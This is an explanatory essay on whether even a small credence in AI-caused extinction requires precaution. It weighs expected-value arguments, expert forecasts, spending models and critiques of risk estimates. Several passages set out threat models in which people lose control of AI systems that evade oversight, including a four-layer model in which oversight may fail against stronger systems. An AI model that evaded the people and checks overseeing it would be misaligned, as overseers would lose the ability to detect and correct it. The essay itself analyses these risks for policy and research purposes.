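# Whether a Small Chance of AI Catastrophe Still Requires Precaution

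## What it means to disbelieve in AI catastrophe

An AI catastrophe is an event in which artificial intelligence (AI) causes human extinction, or a loss of comparable size and permanence. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) explains the two most commonly discussed routes to it for general readers. Somebody might use a very capable system to make, for instance, a biological weapon, or people might lose control of a system that has become better than they are at planning, hacking and evading oversight. Today's systems are not capable enough for the second route. The dispute is about how likely disaster is from the systems that companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are trying to build next.

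Most people who say they don't believe in AI catastrophe mean that it is unlikely, with a probability of perhaps one percent or much less, rather than impossible. There is an argument that this belief doesn't settle whether precaution is required, because even a one percent chance of killing everyone would put AI developers under strong duties of care. These are obligations to take reasonable steps to avoid harming the people their conduct puts at risk. Whether the argument works depends partly on how small a probability the disbeliever assigns, and partly on what it means to assign a small probability at all.

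### Belief, credence and expected value

A credence is a person's degree of confidence that something is true, on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Someone who trusts a forecast of a 30 percent chance of rain has a credence of 0.3 in rain. Outright belief has no degrees. A shopper who believes outright that the bakery closes at six treats that as given and plans the afternoon around it. People rely on outright belief for most of daily life because they don't have time to keep track of a probability for every such fact.

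A person can believe outright that a harm won't happen and still take precautions against it. A driver setting off for work believes she will arrive unhurt, and has told her colleagues to expect her at nine. She still puts on her seat belt, because her credence in a crash is low but not zero, the belt takes two seconds to fasten, and a crash without it could kill her. A precaution is any step a person takes to lower a risk before knowing whether the harm would occur. A smoke alarm is also a precaution, even in a house whose owners fully expect it never to burn. With AI, precautions range from testing and safety spending to delaying a system or halting work on it.

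Expected value is the usual tool for judging whether a precaution is worth taking. It is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For example, a driver can buy a $4 parking ticket or take a one-in-ten chance of a $60 fine. Skipping the ticket has an expected cost of $6, so buying it is the better deal, even though she would escape the fine nine times out of ten. The expected harm of a single bad outcome is likewise the size of the harm multiplied by its probability.

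We therefore learn very little about a speaker's credence from "I don't believe AI will kill us". Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent can say it, since she thinks survival is nine times likelier, and so can someone who puts it at 1 percent or one in a million. Three airline passengers with those same credences about a crash could all say "I don't believe this plane will crash", yet the first should get off the plane and the third has no reason to worry. For extinction, with roughly eight billion people alive, the three credences correspond to 800 million, 80 million and 8,000 expected deaths, a 100,000-fold range.

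### The probabilities that people give

The most elaborate attempt to collect such numbers, now mostly of historical interest, was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers, and 80 "superforecasters", people with proven records on short-range questions. Over four stages they made forecasts, explained their reasons and tried to change one another's minds. Nobody could be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction, so the organisers rewarded participants for predicting each other's forecasts.

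The median AI expert gave a 3 percent probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two academics critical of such forecasts, stress in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that estimates also varied widely within each group. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12 percent or higher and another quarter gave 0.25 percent or lower, while three quarters of the superforecasters gave 1 percent or lower. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of paid argument. When the Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed for a smaller joint project, the concerned group put the chance of AI causing an existential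 catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 percent.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate on the 38 near-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025, so their accuracy so far doesn't help resolve their disagreement. Even if one group had done better, skill over three years may be a poor guide to skill over eighty. The forecasts are also old, since participants entered their last ones on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

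A year later, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no deadline. The 1,321 people who answered that version gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, which suggests that a minority gave very high numbers. The choice of respondents matters at least as much as the wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5 percent, on a slightly altered question, among people who had chosen to attend a Harvard event on the subject.

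The newest panel figures, from May and June 2026, are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Experts estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of the world's people within a five-year period. The median estimate was 2 percent if AI in 2030 is still just a capable assistant to human workers, and 10 percent if by then it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Losing a tenth of humanity is a much lower bar than extinction, so comparing these figures with the tournament's 3 percent does not show that experts have raised their estimate. The gap between the two scenarios is more useful, because it shows how much a person's estimate of the risk can depend on how fast they expect AI to advance.

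*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses an even lower threshold for catastrophe: a million deaths or $100 billion in losses could qualify. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk for the paper and judged 18 of them more than 10 percent likely to have catastrophic outcomes by 2030 under business as usual. Someone could accept all of these ratings and still think extinction extremely unlikely.

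Some of the highest estimates come from people who work on the technology. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that AI endangers human life. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science (research on making AI systems pursue what people intend), wrote in support that AI could kill all humans. Fortune (2026) quotes his estimate: "I personally think it is greater than 10 percent within the next decade." That means by 2036, though some accounts say 2030, including *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026), which quotes Hubinger correctly but shortens the period in paraphrase. Hubinger considers the risk from current models low and worries about superintelligence that arises when AI systems build better AI systems, according to City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*.

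Others give higher estimates. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, at about 50 percent with no time limit, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI at a reported 70 percent within three years if there is neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10 to 25 percent. Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer, says 10 to 20 percent, though he also says that anyone who offers such a number is making a wild guess.

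Prominent dismissers mostly decline to give a number, and none of the statements quoted here amounts to a credence of zero. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs and one of the best-known sceptics, calls every estimate a wild guess, but Scribner quotes him as adding that AI doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". That puts an upper limit on his estimate only for readers who know how likely he thinks nuclear war is. Shendruk, a journalist, calls the usual figure "a hunch with a percent sign" and notes that religions have wrongly predicted the end of the world for thousands of years. Narayanan and Kapoor remark that governments "don't worry too much about x-risk [existential risk] from alien invasions". They think the numbers are too poorly grounded to guide policy, but they don't call the danger negligible.

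### Why a credence near zero is hard to defend

Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising credences, a person multiplies her earlier credence by a factor that depends on how well the new evidence fits the hypothesis. If her credence in AI catastrophe starts at exactly zero, it has to stay there whatever she sees, including the catastrophe itself, because zero times anything is zero.

Forecasters also have a practical reason to avoid a probability of zero. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, a person who gave probability *p* to something that then happened scores log *p*, which falls without limit as *p* approaches zero. A forecast of zero for an event that occurs therefore receives an infinite penalty, which, as Narayanan and Kapoor observe, no later run of good forecasts can offset. They also observe that scoring rules barely penalize overstating rare risks, which gives forecasters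 a motive to estimate high. The logarithmic rule does not help forecasters choose between 1 percent and one in a million.

A very small credence above zero runs into a different difficulty. Suppose a sceptic has an argument that AI cannot destroy humanity, say because such systems will never have aims of their own. Write *A* for "the argument is sound" and *C* for catastrophe. Then

P(*C*) = P(*C* given *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*C* given not-*A*) × P(not-*A*).

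If the argument, when sound, rules catastrophe out, the first product is zero and only the second remains. A sceptic who is 99 percent sure of the argument, and who would put the risk at 1 percent without it, ends up with 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. To reach one in a million, she would have to be 99.99 percent sure of the argument, which is a lot of confidence in a contested claim about machines that nobody has built yet. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Narayanan and Kapoor quote, makes the general point that error in the risk assessment "often dominates in low-probability, high-consequence risks". Narayanan and Kapoor accept this principle but conclude that nobody can use a model to calculate the probability that the model itself is wrong, so anyone who follows Bostrom has to guess that part.

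The sceptic's best reply is to bring more arguments. If there are two separate reasons why AI will not destroy us, catastrophe requires both to fail. If each has a one in ten chance of failing, independently of the other, the chance that both fail is 1 percent. A third such reason lowers it to one in a thousand. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) offers a way to find out how far this reasoning can go. It starts from two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Anyone who expects humanity to survive must expect one of these premises to fail, and the paper describes four main ways that could happen.

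In a *technical plateau*, scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy us. In a *cultural plateau*, humanity bans the research. Under *alignment*, extremely powerful systems exist but their goals keep them from destroying us. Under *oversight*, some systems do have destructive goals, but people can reliably detect and disable them. Each is a layer of protection, like a slice in a stack of Swiss cheese, and disaster happens only if all four fail. The probability of destruction is the chance that the first layer fails, times the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. The table gives five imaginary people's probabilities that each layer works if the layers above it have failed.

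| | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| **Humanity destroyed** | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.88% | 65.61% |

The moderate optimist, for example, gets 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625. Because the chances are multiplied, the strong optimist and the pessimist, who differ by a factor of nine on each layer's chance of failing, differ by a factor of 6,561 on the resulting probability.

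For someone who already has a credence in destruction, it is more useful to do the calculation in reverse and find how reliable the layers would have to be. If all four layers are equally good, a 10 percent credence in destruction requires each to work with a probability of about 44 percent. A 1 percent credence requires about 68 percent for each layer, and a credence of one in a million requires about 97 percent. A credence of zero requires at least one layer to be certain to work.

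Cappelen and colleagues think that even the strong optimist's 90 percent for each layer is too high, let alone 97 percent, and they give a reason for doubting each one. Money and talent are pouring into AI, and the systems may come to speed up their own improvement, so a technical plateau looks less likely. A ban needs nearly every country to give up a large advantage. Powerful systems could easily have goals that conflict with ours, because resources are scarce and we plan to control them. Oversight has to keep working against ever stronger systems for a very long time, and a steady risk of one in 10,000 a year adds up to about 9.5 percent over a thousand years. On these grounds they put the overall probability of destruction at 5 percent or more. A sceptic can contest any of the four reasons, but cannot use the model to reach a tiny probability without taking a position on them.

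She also has to watch for layers that fail together. If alignment fails because nobody understands what goes on inside these systems, oversight is more likely to fail too, because it needs the same understanding. The 90 percent that seemed fair for oversight alone is then too high, and the product should use the lower figure for oversight after alignment has failed.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne use "destroyed" broadly, to include near-extinction and a permanent loss of human autonomy as well as extinction, and they look ahead a few thousand years. Their 5 percent therefore does not contradict a superforecaster's 0.38 percent for extinction by 2100. The philosopher Leonard Dung raised a deeper objection, that the four stories may not cover every way humanity could survive. For instance, humanity might survive because many AI systems exist and the friendly ones hold the others in check.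 Every omitted route to survival makes the estimated risk too high, so the method gives only an upper bound. Models that start from the ways AI might destroy us leave out routes to disaster instead, so they may give a lower bound.

In their reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that the figure is an upper bound but doubt that it is far off. They compare it to guessing whether a friend will come to a party by listing the reasons he might stay away, such as illness, a better party or a cancelled babysitter. The list may be incomplete, but it would be odd if he stayed away for a reason that was not on it. Adding a fifth layer for all the routes that nobody has listed shows how much Dung's point could help the sceptic. If that layer has an even chance of working, the moderate optimist's 6.25 percent drops to about 3 percent. To bring it down to one in a million, the layer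 would need a more than 99.99 percent chance of working.

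## The argument from expected harm

Suppose a developer has gone through the sceptics' arguments and settled on a credence of 1 percent in AI catastrophe. She thinks humanity will almost certainly be fine, and she would like to get on with building her system. According to the argument from expected harm, she still has to take precautions. The argument has five premises:

1. The developer gives AI catastrophe a small but real credence, such as 1 percent.
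2. Her work therefore carries a very large expected harm.
3. She could take precautions that would cut this expected harm by more than they cost.
4. Anyone who exposes other people to such a harm owes them those precautions.
5. The duty holds even if she thinks that the harm will probably not occur.

People already reason this way in ordinary life. Suppose a demolition firm is 99 percent sure that an old block of flats is empty. The blast would kill anyone inside, and sending a worker through the building takes an hour. Nearly everyone would say that the firm has to send the worker. The high probability that the building was empty would not excuse the firm for skipping the check.

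Premise 3, that the precautions are worth their cost, is much harder to establish for AI than for the flats. An hour's search will find almost anyone in the flats, but nobody knows how well a given precaution would work against an AI system that doesn't exist yet. Precautions with AI may also cost a great deal, while the search costs almost nothing.

Stating the premises separately helps to locate a disagreement. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, an essay by a philosopher, says that people who confidently dismiss AI risk seldom make clear which premise they reject. They may be sure that the risk is negligible, or they may accept that it isn't and think people should ignore it anyway. The essay considers both positions unreasonable and bases its own case on very modest probabilities. It argues that nothing in principle prevents artificial superintelligence and that nobody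 can be confident it is more than a decade away, so a reasonable person should allow at least a 1 percent chance that it comes soon. If a superintelligent system, once built, had a 1 percent chance of destroying humanity, the combined probability would be one in 10,000.

### Counting expected deaths

The second premise is persuasive because the developer's 1 percent corresponds to 80 million expected deaths, about eleven times the reported death toll of Covid-19.

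The figure of 80 million deaths is an average over a 99 percent chance of no extinction and a 1 percent chance that everyone dies. It therefore already takes full account of a developer's reply that the catastrophe probably won't happen. This is the main reason for accepting premise 5. The developer might still reject averages as a guide to action when probabilities are very small, but that is the separate dispute about fanaticism. The figure also covers AI development as a whole, and one company's share may be much smaller.

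A decision about precautions depends less on the total expected harm than on how much a precaution would reduce it. Jacob Tsimerman, who has announced that he is leaving mathematical research for AI safety, asked the mathematician Timothy Gowers to advise a new Mathematical AI Safety Institute. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) explains that he agreed because he didn't know how worried he ought to be, not because he was as worried as Tsimerman. He reasons that if mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 percent, the work is surely worth doing, because it saves more than eight million lives in expectation.

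The calculation is correct if the 0.1 percent means 0.1 percentage points, for instance a fall in risk from 1 percent to 0.9 percent. The world's population is somewhat over eight billion, and a thousandth of eight billion is eight million. If mathematicians instead removed a thousandth of an existing 1 percent risk, the expected number of lives saved would be about 80,000. That is a hundredth as many, though still a remarkable achievement for one small institute.

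Gowers states the claim as a conditional, and nobody has shown that mathematicians could make so large a difference. Tsimerman himself thinks an international treaty to slow AI down would probably do far more, especially in the short term. How much the risk can fall also depends on how likely a person thinks catastrophe is. For someone who puts the risk at 1 percent, a reduction of 0.1 percentage points would remove a tenth of it. Someone who puts it at one in a million can't use Gowers's figure, because she doesn't think there is that much risk to remove.

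### Jones's model of how much to spend

Premise 3 compares lives with costs, so it needs a common unit. Economists use the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people will pay for small gains in safety. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their risk of dying this year by one in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, explain that US agencies infer such amounts mainly from the extra pay workers receive for dangerous jobs. The agencies use values of around $10 million when deciding which safety rules are worth having.

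The economist Charles Jones applies this tool to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). In 2024 he had asked whether the growth AI may bring is worth the danger, but here he takes it as given that companies will develop AI. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. Average output per person in the United States is about $85,000 a year, so Americans should be willing to give up more than a year's income to remove the risk entirely. Jones compares this with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of around 0.3 percent. He claims only that societies do make sacrifices on this scale, not that 4 percent was the right amount.

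Willingness to pay is only half of the calculation, because money spent on safety may achieve little. Jones therefore models a person with income *y* who spends *x* on reducing the risk and consumes the rest, *c* = *y* − *x*. She gets some wellbeing *u*(*c*) from what she consumes now. If humanity survives, she also gets the rest of her life, with a value *V*. Writing *δ*(*x*) for the probability of extinction after she has spent *x*, she chooses *x* to make

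*u*(*y* − *x*) + (1 − *δ*(*x*)) × *V*

as large as possible. She should keep spending until another dollar of consumption would be worth exactly as much to her as the extra chance of survival that the dollar would buy. Rearranging that condition gives a formula for *s*, the share of income that should go to safety:

*s*/(1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. Jones thinks it plausible that a 1 percent rise in spending would lower the risk by at least 0.01 percent of its current level, so he enters 0.01. He enters 1 percent for the risk. He measures the value of life in years of consumption. The average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so $10 million is roughly 180 years' worth. The product is 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8 percent, so *s* is also about 1.8 percent of GDP.

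For a more exact answer, Jones specifies how the risk responds to spending. In his baseline case, the initial risk is 1 percent, the danger lies ten years ahead, and spending can remove at most half of the risk. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of it, lowering it to 0.75 percent. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, or 8.3 percent if the initial risk is 0.5 percent.

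Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran a Monte Carlo simulation, solving the model 10 million times with randomly drawn inputs. The risk ranged from zero to 2 percent, the share of it that spending could remove ranged from none to all, and the value of a life ranged from $5 million to $15 million. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in about 65 percent of runs and zero in 33 percent. The zeros came mostly from runs that combined a low risk with ineffective spending. In the baseline case, an initial risk of 0.1 percent is low enough to make optimal spending zero.

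However, the large percentages are inconsistent with Jones's own inputs. Spending 15.8 percent of income every year for ten years costs about 1.6 years' income, or about $134,000 per person. In the model, this spending lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. At $10 million a life, that reduction of 0.33 percentage points is worth about $33,000 per person, a quarter of the cost.

The mismatch seems to arise because the model assumes that ten years of spending reduce the risk but counts only one year of lost consumption as the cost. If all ten years are counted, the best level of spending in the baseline case is zero, and it stays at zero until the initial risk exceeds about 2.4 percent. The same correction changes the rough estimate from 1.8 percent of GDP every year to 1.8 percent of a single year's GDP spread over the decade, or around $56 billion a year for the United States.

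Later versions keep the original conclusions. Jones's slides from August 2025 repeat the baseline and the simulation results, though they end with the more modest claim that $100 billion a year is "straightforward to justify". Jones has since published the paper as a chapter of *The Economics of Transformative AI*, where he still recommends spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year in most scenarios. In an interview with Gilson (2026), he said he couldn't give an exact figure but that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now". That statement could well be true even if 15.8 percent is far too high, but it depends on what the first few billion dollars would achieve.

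### What the first precautions would buy

Shulman and Thornley ask whether one particular package is worth buying, not how much spending would be ideal. The package includes AI safety research, vaccine development, better laboratory safety and measures against nuclear war. They project that it would cost the US government less than $400 billion over a decade, and expect it to cut at least 0.1 percentage points from the chance of a disaster that kills at least five billion people.

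Such a disaster would kill at least five in nine people, so the package lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million Americans, this saves 181,500 lives in expectation. Shulman and Thornley value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range, for a total of $1.27 trillion. They then discount the benefits by 7 percent a year for ten years, as if the entire reduction in risk came at the end of the decade, which leaves $646 billion. The package's benefits are still well above its cost, even though they count only American lives.

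The calculation depends on the estimated risk reduction of 0.1 percentage points. To support this figure, Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a huge set of worlds that match ours on the available evidence, and they claim that the package would prevent a global catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. That threshold may well be low, but it rests on judgement rather than measurement. Most of the money would go towards preventing pandemics, and at most $10 billion towards AI safety and governance, so a sceptic about AI risk could accept the whole calculation and attribute the benefit to pandemic measures such as vaccines.

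The same method works for AI alone. The table assumes a precaution that reduces the risk by a tenth, whatever a person believes that risk to be. The last column counts only American lives, at $10 million each, with no discount for delay.

| Credence in extinction from AI | Expected lives saved worldwide | Value of the American lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 million | $33 trillion |
| 1% | 8 million | $3.3 trillion |
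| 0.1% | 800,000 | $330 billion |
| One in 10,000 | 80,000 | $33 billion |
| One in a million | 800 | $330 million |

A $10 billion programme that removed a tenth of the risk would be worth funding for anyone who puts the chance of catastrophe above about one in 33,000. If it removed only a thousandth of the risk, the threshold would rise to about 0.3 percent, so someone who puts the chance at 1 percent should still favour it. For that person, the programme would break even if it removed 0.03 percent of the risk, lowering it from 1 percent to 0.9997 percent.

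Jones's baseline implies that $10 billion would remove only about 0.01 percent of the risk, which is why the optimal spending in his model is zero once the full cost is included. But he started from a guess about what spending an entire year's GDP would achieve. That is a poor guide to the effect of the first $10 billion, because that money would presumably go to the most promising work. Shulman and Thornley expect steeply diminishing returns for this reason. They put worldwide spending on catastrophic AI risk at under $100 million a year, based on a 2020 estimate, and conclude that governments still have many cheap opportunities to reduce it. At a credence of 1 percent, then, premise 3 looks fairly safe for inexpensive precautions but much less safe for any that would cost several percent of GDP.

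Computing power is often the scarce resource in an AI company. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that gives 50 percent of its computing power to making its systems more capable, 45 percent to customers and 5 percent to safety research. Over 18 months of rapid progress, the lab moves some of the customers' share to safety research, more of it in the early months. In the model, customers lose the equivalent of about two months' service, and the probability that humans permanently lose control of AI falls from 25 percent to 14 percent. If safety research reduced a 1 percent risk in the same proportion, the risk would fall to about 0.56 percent.

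That would be an excellent bargain, but Gan assumes both the initial risk and the rate at which research reduces it. The model is useful for comparing ways to fund safety research, but it is not evidence that the research works. Safety research can also help make systems more capable, so some of what a developer counts as precaution could bring the danger closer.

### Future generations

The 80 million expected deaths are all deaths of people alive now. The argument from expected harm therefore doesn't rely on longtermism, a family of views that give great weight to how humanity's long-term future goes, although many people associate concern about extinction with those views. Nanda made this point in *Simplify EA Pitches to “Holy Shit, X-Risk”*, addressing fellow effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. He argued that if AI has at least a 1 percent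 chance of causing an existential catastrophe in his lifetime, that is reason enough to act under most moral views, and discussing future generations is an unnecessary distraction. Shulman and Thornley's package is also worth funding without counting future generations. About 80 percent of the American life-years it saves would go to people alive today, and their share of the benefit is worth $517 billion, still more than the cost.

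Counting future people makes the expected harm much larger. The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimates that an existential catastrophe would be a loss equivalent to more than 10¹⁶ (ten thousand trillion) human lives, and he calls this conservative because it leaves out space colonisation and digital minds. On that estimate, lowering the risk by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. If we count only the eight billion people alive today, the same reduction would be worth 80. Thorstad's *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* quotes Bostrom's calculation at the start of a series on how such estimates become inflated.

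Shulman and Thornley see two drawbacks in basing public policy on such numbers. First, many people deny that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed. In one survey they cite, only 23 percent of respondents judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction, although 50 percent of those prompted to think about the long term did. Second, they say the argument "overshoots" because it implies that governments should demand extreme sacrifices from people now for minuscule reductions in risk, for example by cutting pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies whose residents could rebuild civilisation. A democratic government that tried this would lose the support of most voters.

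An analysis can count future people without letting them dominate it. In one variant, Jones counts a single future generation as large as the present one and values each of its lives at twice the remaining life of an average American today. This triples what is at stake and raises his optimal spending from 15.8 to 29.5 percent of GDP. When all ten years of costs are counted, it lowers the risk at which spending becomes worthwhile from about 2.4 percent to about 0.8 percent. A developer who puts the risk at 1 percent would then be just above that threshold instead of well below it. Counting future generations can therefore change the conclusion for someone who thinks precautions are expensive and not very effective. It isn't needed to justify precautions that are cheap and work reasonably well, because the benefit to people alive today is enough.

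### From a society's budget to a developer's duty

In Jones's model, the person who pays for safety is also the person whose life it protects, but when a developer pays, nearly all the lives at risk are other people's. Take a company with 5,000 employees. If it counted only their lives, removing a 1 percent risk of extinction would be worth 5,000 × $100,000, or $500 million. For 330 million Americans, it would be worth $33 trillion. A company acting only in its own interest could therefore reject a precaution worth far more to everyone else than it would cost.

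Jones ends his paper by observing that AI labs create huge externalities, the economic term for harms that fall on outsiders. Competition makes the problem worse. As he explained to Gilson, each lab can reason that it should stay in the race because the race will go on even if it slows down, and because it may be safer than its rivals. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. In its model, once the market is large enough, firms race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value.

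The public may not correct this by demanding more safety. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) argues that awareness of extinction risk makes people more impatient, because they see less chance of a future to enjoy. People can partly offset their own mortality by having children, but extinction would kill the children too. A greater threat would therefore weaken the incentive to invest in avoiding it. The effect should be slight for someone who puts the risk at 1 percent, since a 99 percent chance of a future is nearly as good as a certain one, and larger for people who think disaster is likely.

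Even if society has worked out exactly how much to spend, it doesn't follow that a developer owes the money. Jones notes that his framework would apply equally well to asteroids. If astronomers found a 1 percent chance of a deadly impact, the same formula might justify a large programme to deflect the asteroid, but no company would owe the cost on the ground that it had created the danger. The formula doesn't include whether anyone created the danger. A government could pay for all the worthwhile AI precautions out of general taxation, or through the tax Jones suggests on GPUs, the chips that train and run AI systems, and either would satisfy the cost-benefit calculation.

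Premise 4 supplies the missing step with a moral claim. The developer creates the risk and imposes it on people who mostly haven't agreed to it, so she is responsible for taking the precautions. Cost-benefit analysis can neither prove nor replace this claim. Someone could accept every figure in Jones's paper and still hold that a company has done its part when it obeys the law and pays its taxes. It is also possible to find it absurd to put a price on a life and yet be certain that the demolition firm has to search the flats.

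## Imprecise credences: when no single number is justified

Premise 2 relies on the developer's credence of 1 percent, and a critic may ask how anyone arrived at that number. If the evidence supports a credence of one in a million at least as well, the expected harm could be 10,000 times smaller.

Narayanan and Kapoor make the fullest version of this case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. If they announced an 80 percent chance that aliens will land within ten years, nobody would take the figure seriously without evidence, and they think people should treat estimates of extinction risk from AI the same way. A forecaster could defend such a number by citing similar past events, deducing it from a theory, or showing a good record on other forecasts. They argue that all three defences fail for AI.

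### The case against the numbers

An insurer can estimate a driver's chance of a crash from the records of similar drivers, whom statisticians call her reference class. Estimates based on people of her age, in her city or with her make of car might differ by only 20 percent or so, which is good enough for setting a premium. For political events, it is less clear which reference class to use. When Greece looked likely to leave the euro in 2015, a forecaster could have compared it with failed negotiations, countries that quit treaties or forced changes of currency. For AI, people have proposed the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that cause mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that these comparisons have no bearing on the main unknowns, which are whether anyone will build a superintelligent system and whether people would lose control of it.

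A good theory can sometimes make up for missing cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid end a civilisation, but astronomers can estimate how likely that is by extrapolating from the thousands of small impacts they have observed to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. AI risk depends on technical progress and government, for which nobody has a comparable theory. The four-layer model of Cappelen and colleagues yields rough estimates, but only after somebody guesses how likely each layer is to hold.

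The remaining way to justify an estimate is the forecaster's record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, predicting events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G also knows it but never reports less than 1 percent, so when the true probability is one in a million, G's forecast is 10,000 times too high. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing from their scores that F is better, an examiner would need about a hundred million forecasts from each under the logarithmic rule, or about a trillion under the Brier score, which uses the squared gap between forecast and outcome.

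Those totals assume that F and G forecast different sets of events, so one may draw an easier set. If they answer the same questions, their scores differ only on the rare events, and about 100,000 questions should be enough. About a thousand could be enough if every event had a true probability below 1 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far when they call this kind of error "empirically undetectable". But the 2022 tournament had only 38 resolved near-term questions after three years, and a forecaster who scored very well on a thousand questions about dam failures and bank collapses might still have no special insight into superintelligence.

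They also suspect that published estimates tend to be too high because of who gives them. People who believe AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. Election results would soon reveal if a group of forecasters always favoured the incumbent, but nothing comparable will reveal a bias about extinction.

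Their target is public policy. They hold that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that banned the open release of AI models would owe an explanation to everyone who stood to gain from them, and a forecaster's hunch is a poor explanation. They do not object to such forecasts as an academic activity, and allow that they "may be helpful to companies and other private decision makers".

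A developer deciding whether to pay for more testing is making a private decision. It doesn't restrict anyone else's freedom, so she doesn't need a probability that would convince every reasonable citizen, though she still needs a way to decide with so little evidence.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor have said since

Narayanan and Kapoor repeated the critique in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They also describe catastrophic misalignment, meaning disaster from an AI system that acts against its developer's or user's intent, as a "speculative risk", one that may turn out to be zero once people know more. Early in 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was already going to hit or miss, and further measurements settled which. By contrast, more observation now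 would not remove much of the uncertainty about nuclear war in the next decade.

This is a good reason to fund research early, while the answer can still affect what developers build, but a weaker reason to delay other precautions. Until the new measurements came in, the chance of an impact was 2 percent for anyone who had to plan. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects AI to advance much faster, rejects the idea that speculative risks form a separate category.

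In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that governments may sometimes restrict an activity before anyone has demonstrated harm. But they want a stronger justification in such cases, especially if the burden falls on companies that aren't misusing the technology, or if a less restrictive measure would work. They prefer resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Their examples include better screening of synthetic biology orders and paying security experts to find weaknesses in hospital and power grid software.

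In their most recent statement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. They plan to measure how close AI is to automating AI research, which many forecasts of explosive progress depend on. The four theses that set out their position give no probability of extinction and do not withdraw the earlier critique, but they include a call for "a broad portfolio of defenses" centred on resilience. Evidently a person can distrust every published estimate and still favour a good deal of precaution.

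### Three rules for deciding with a range

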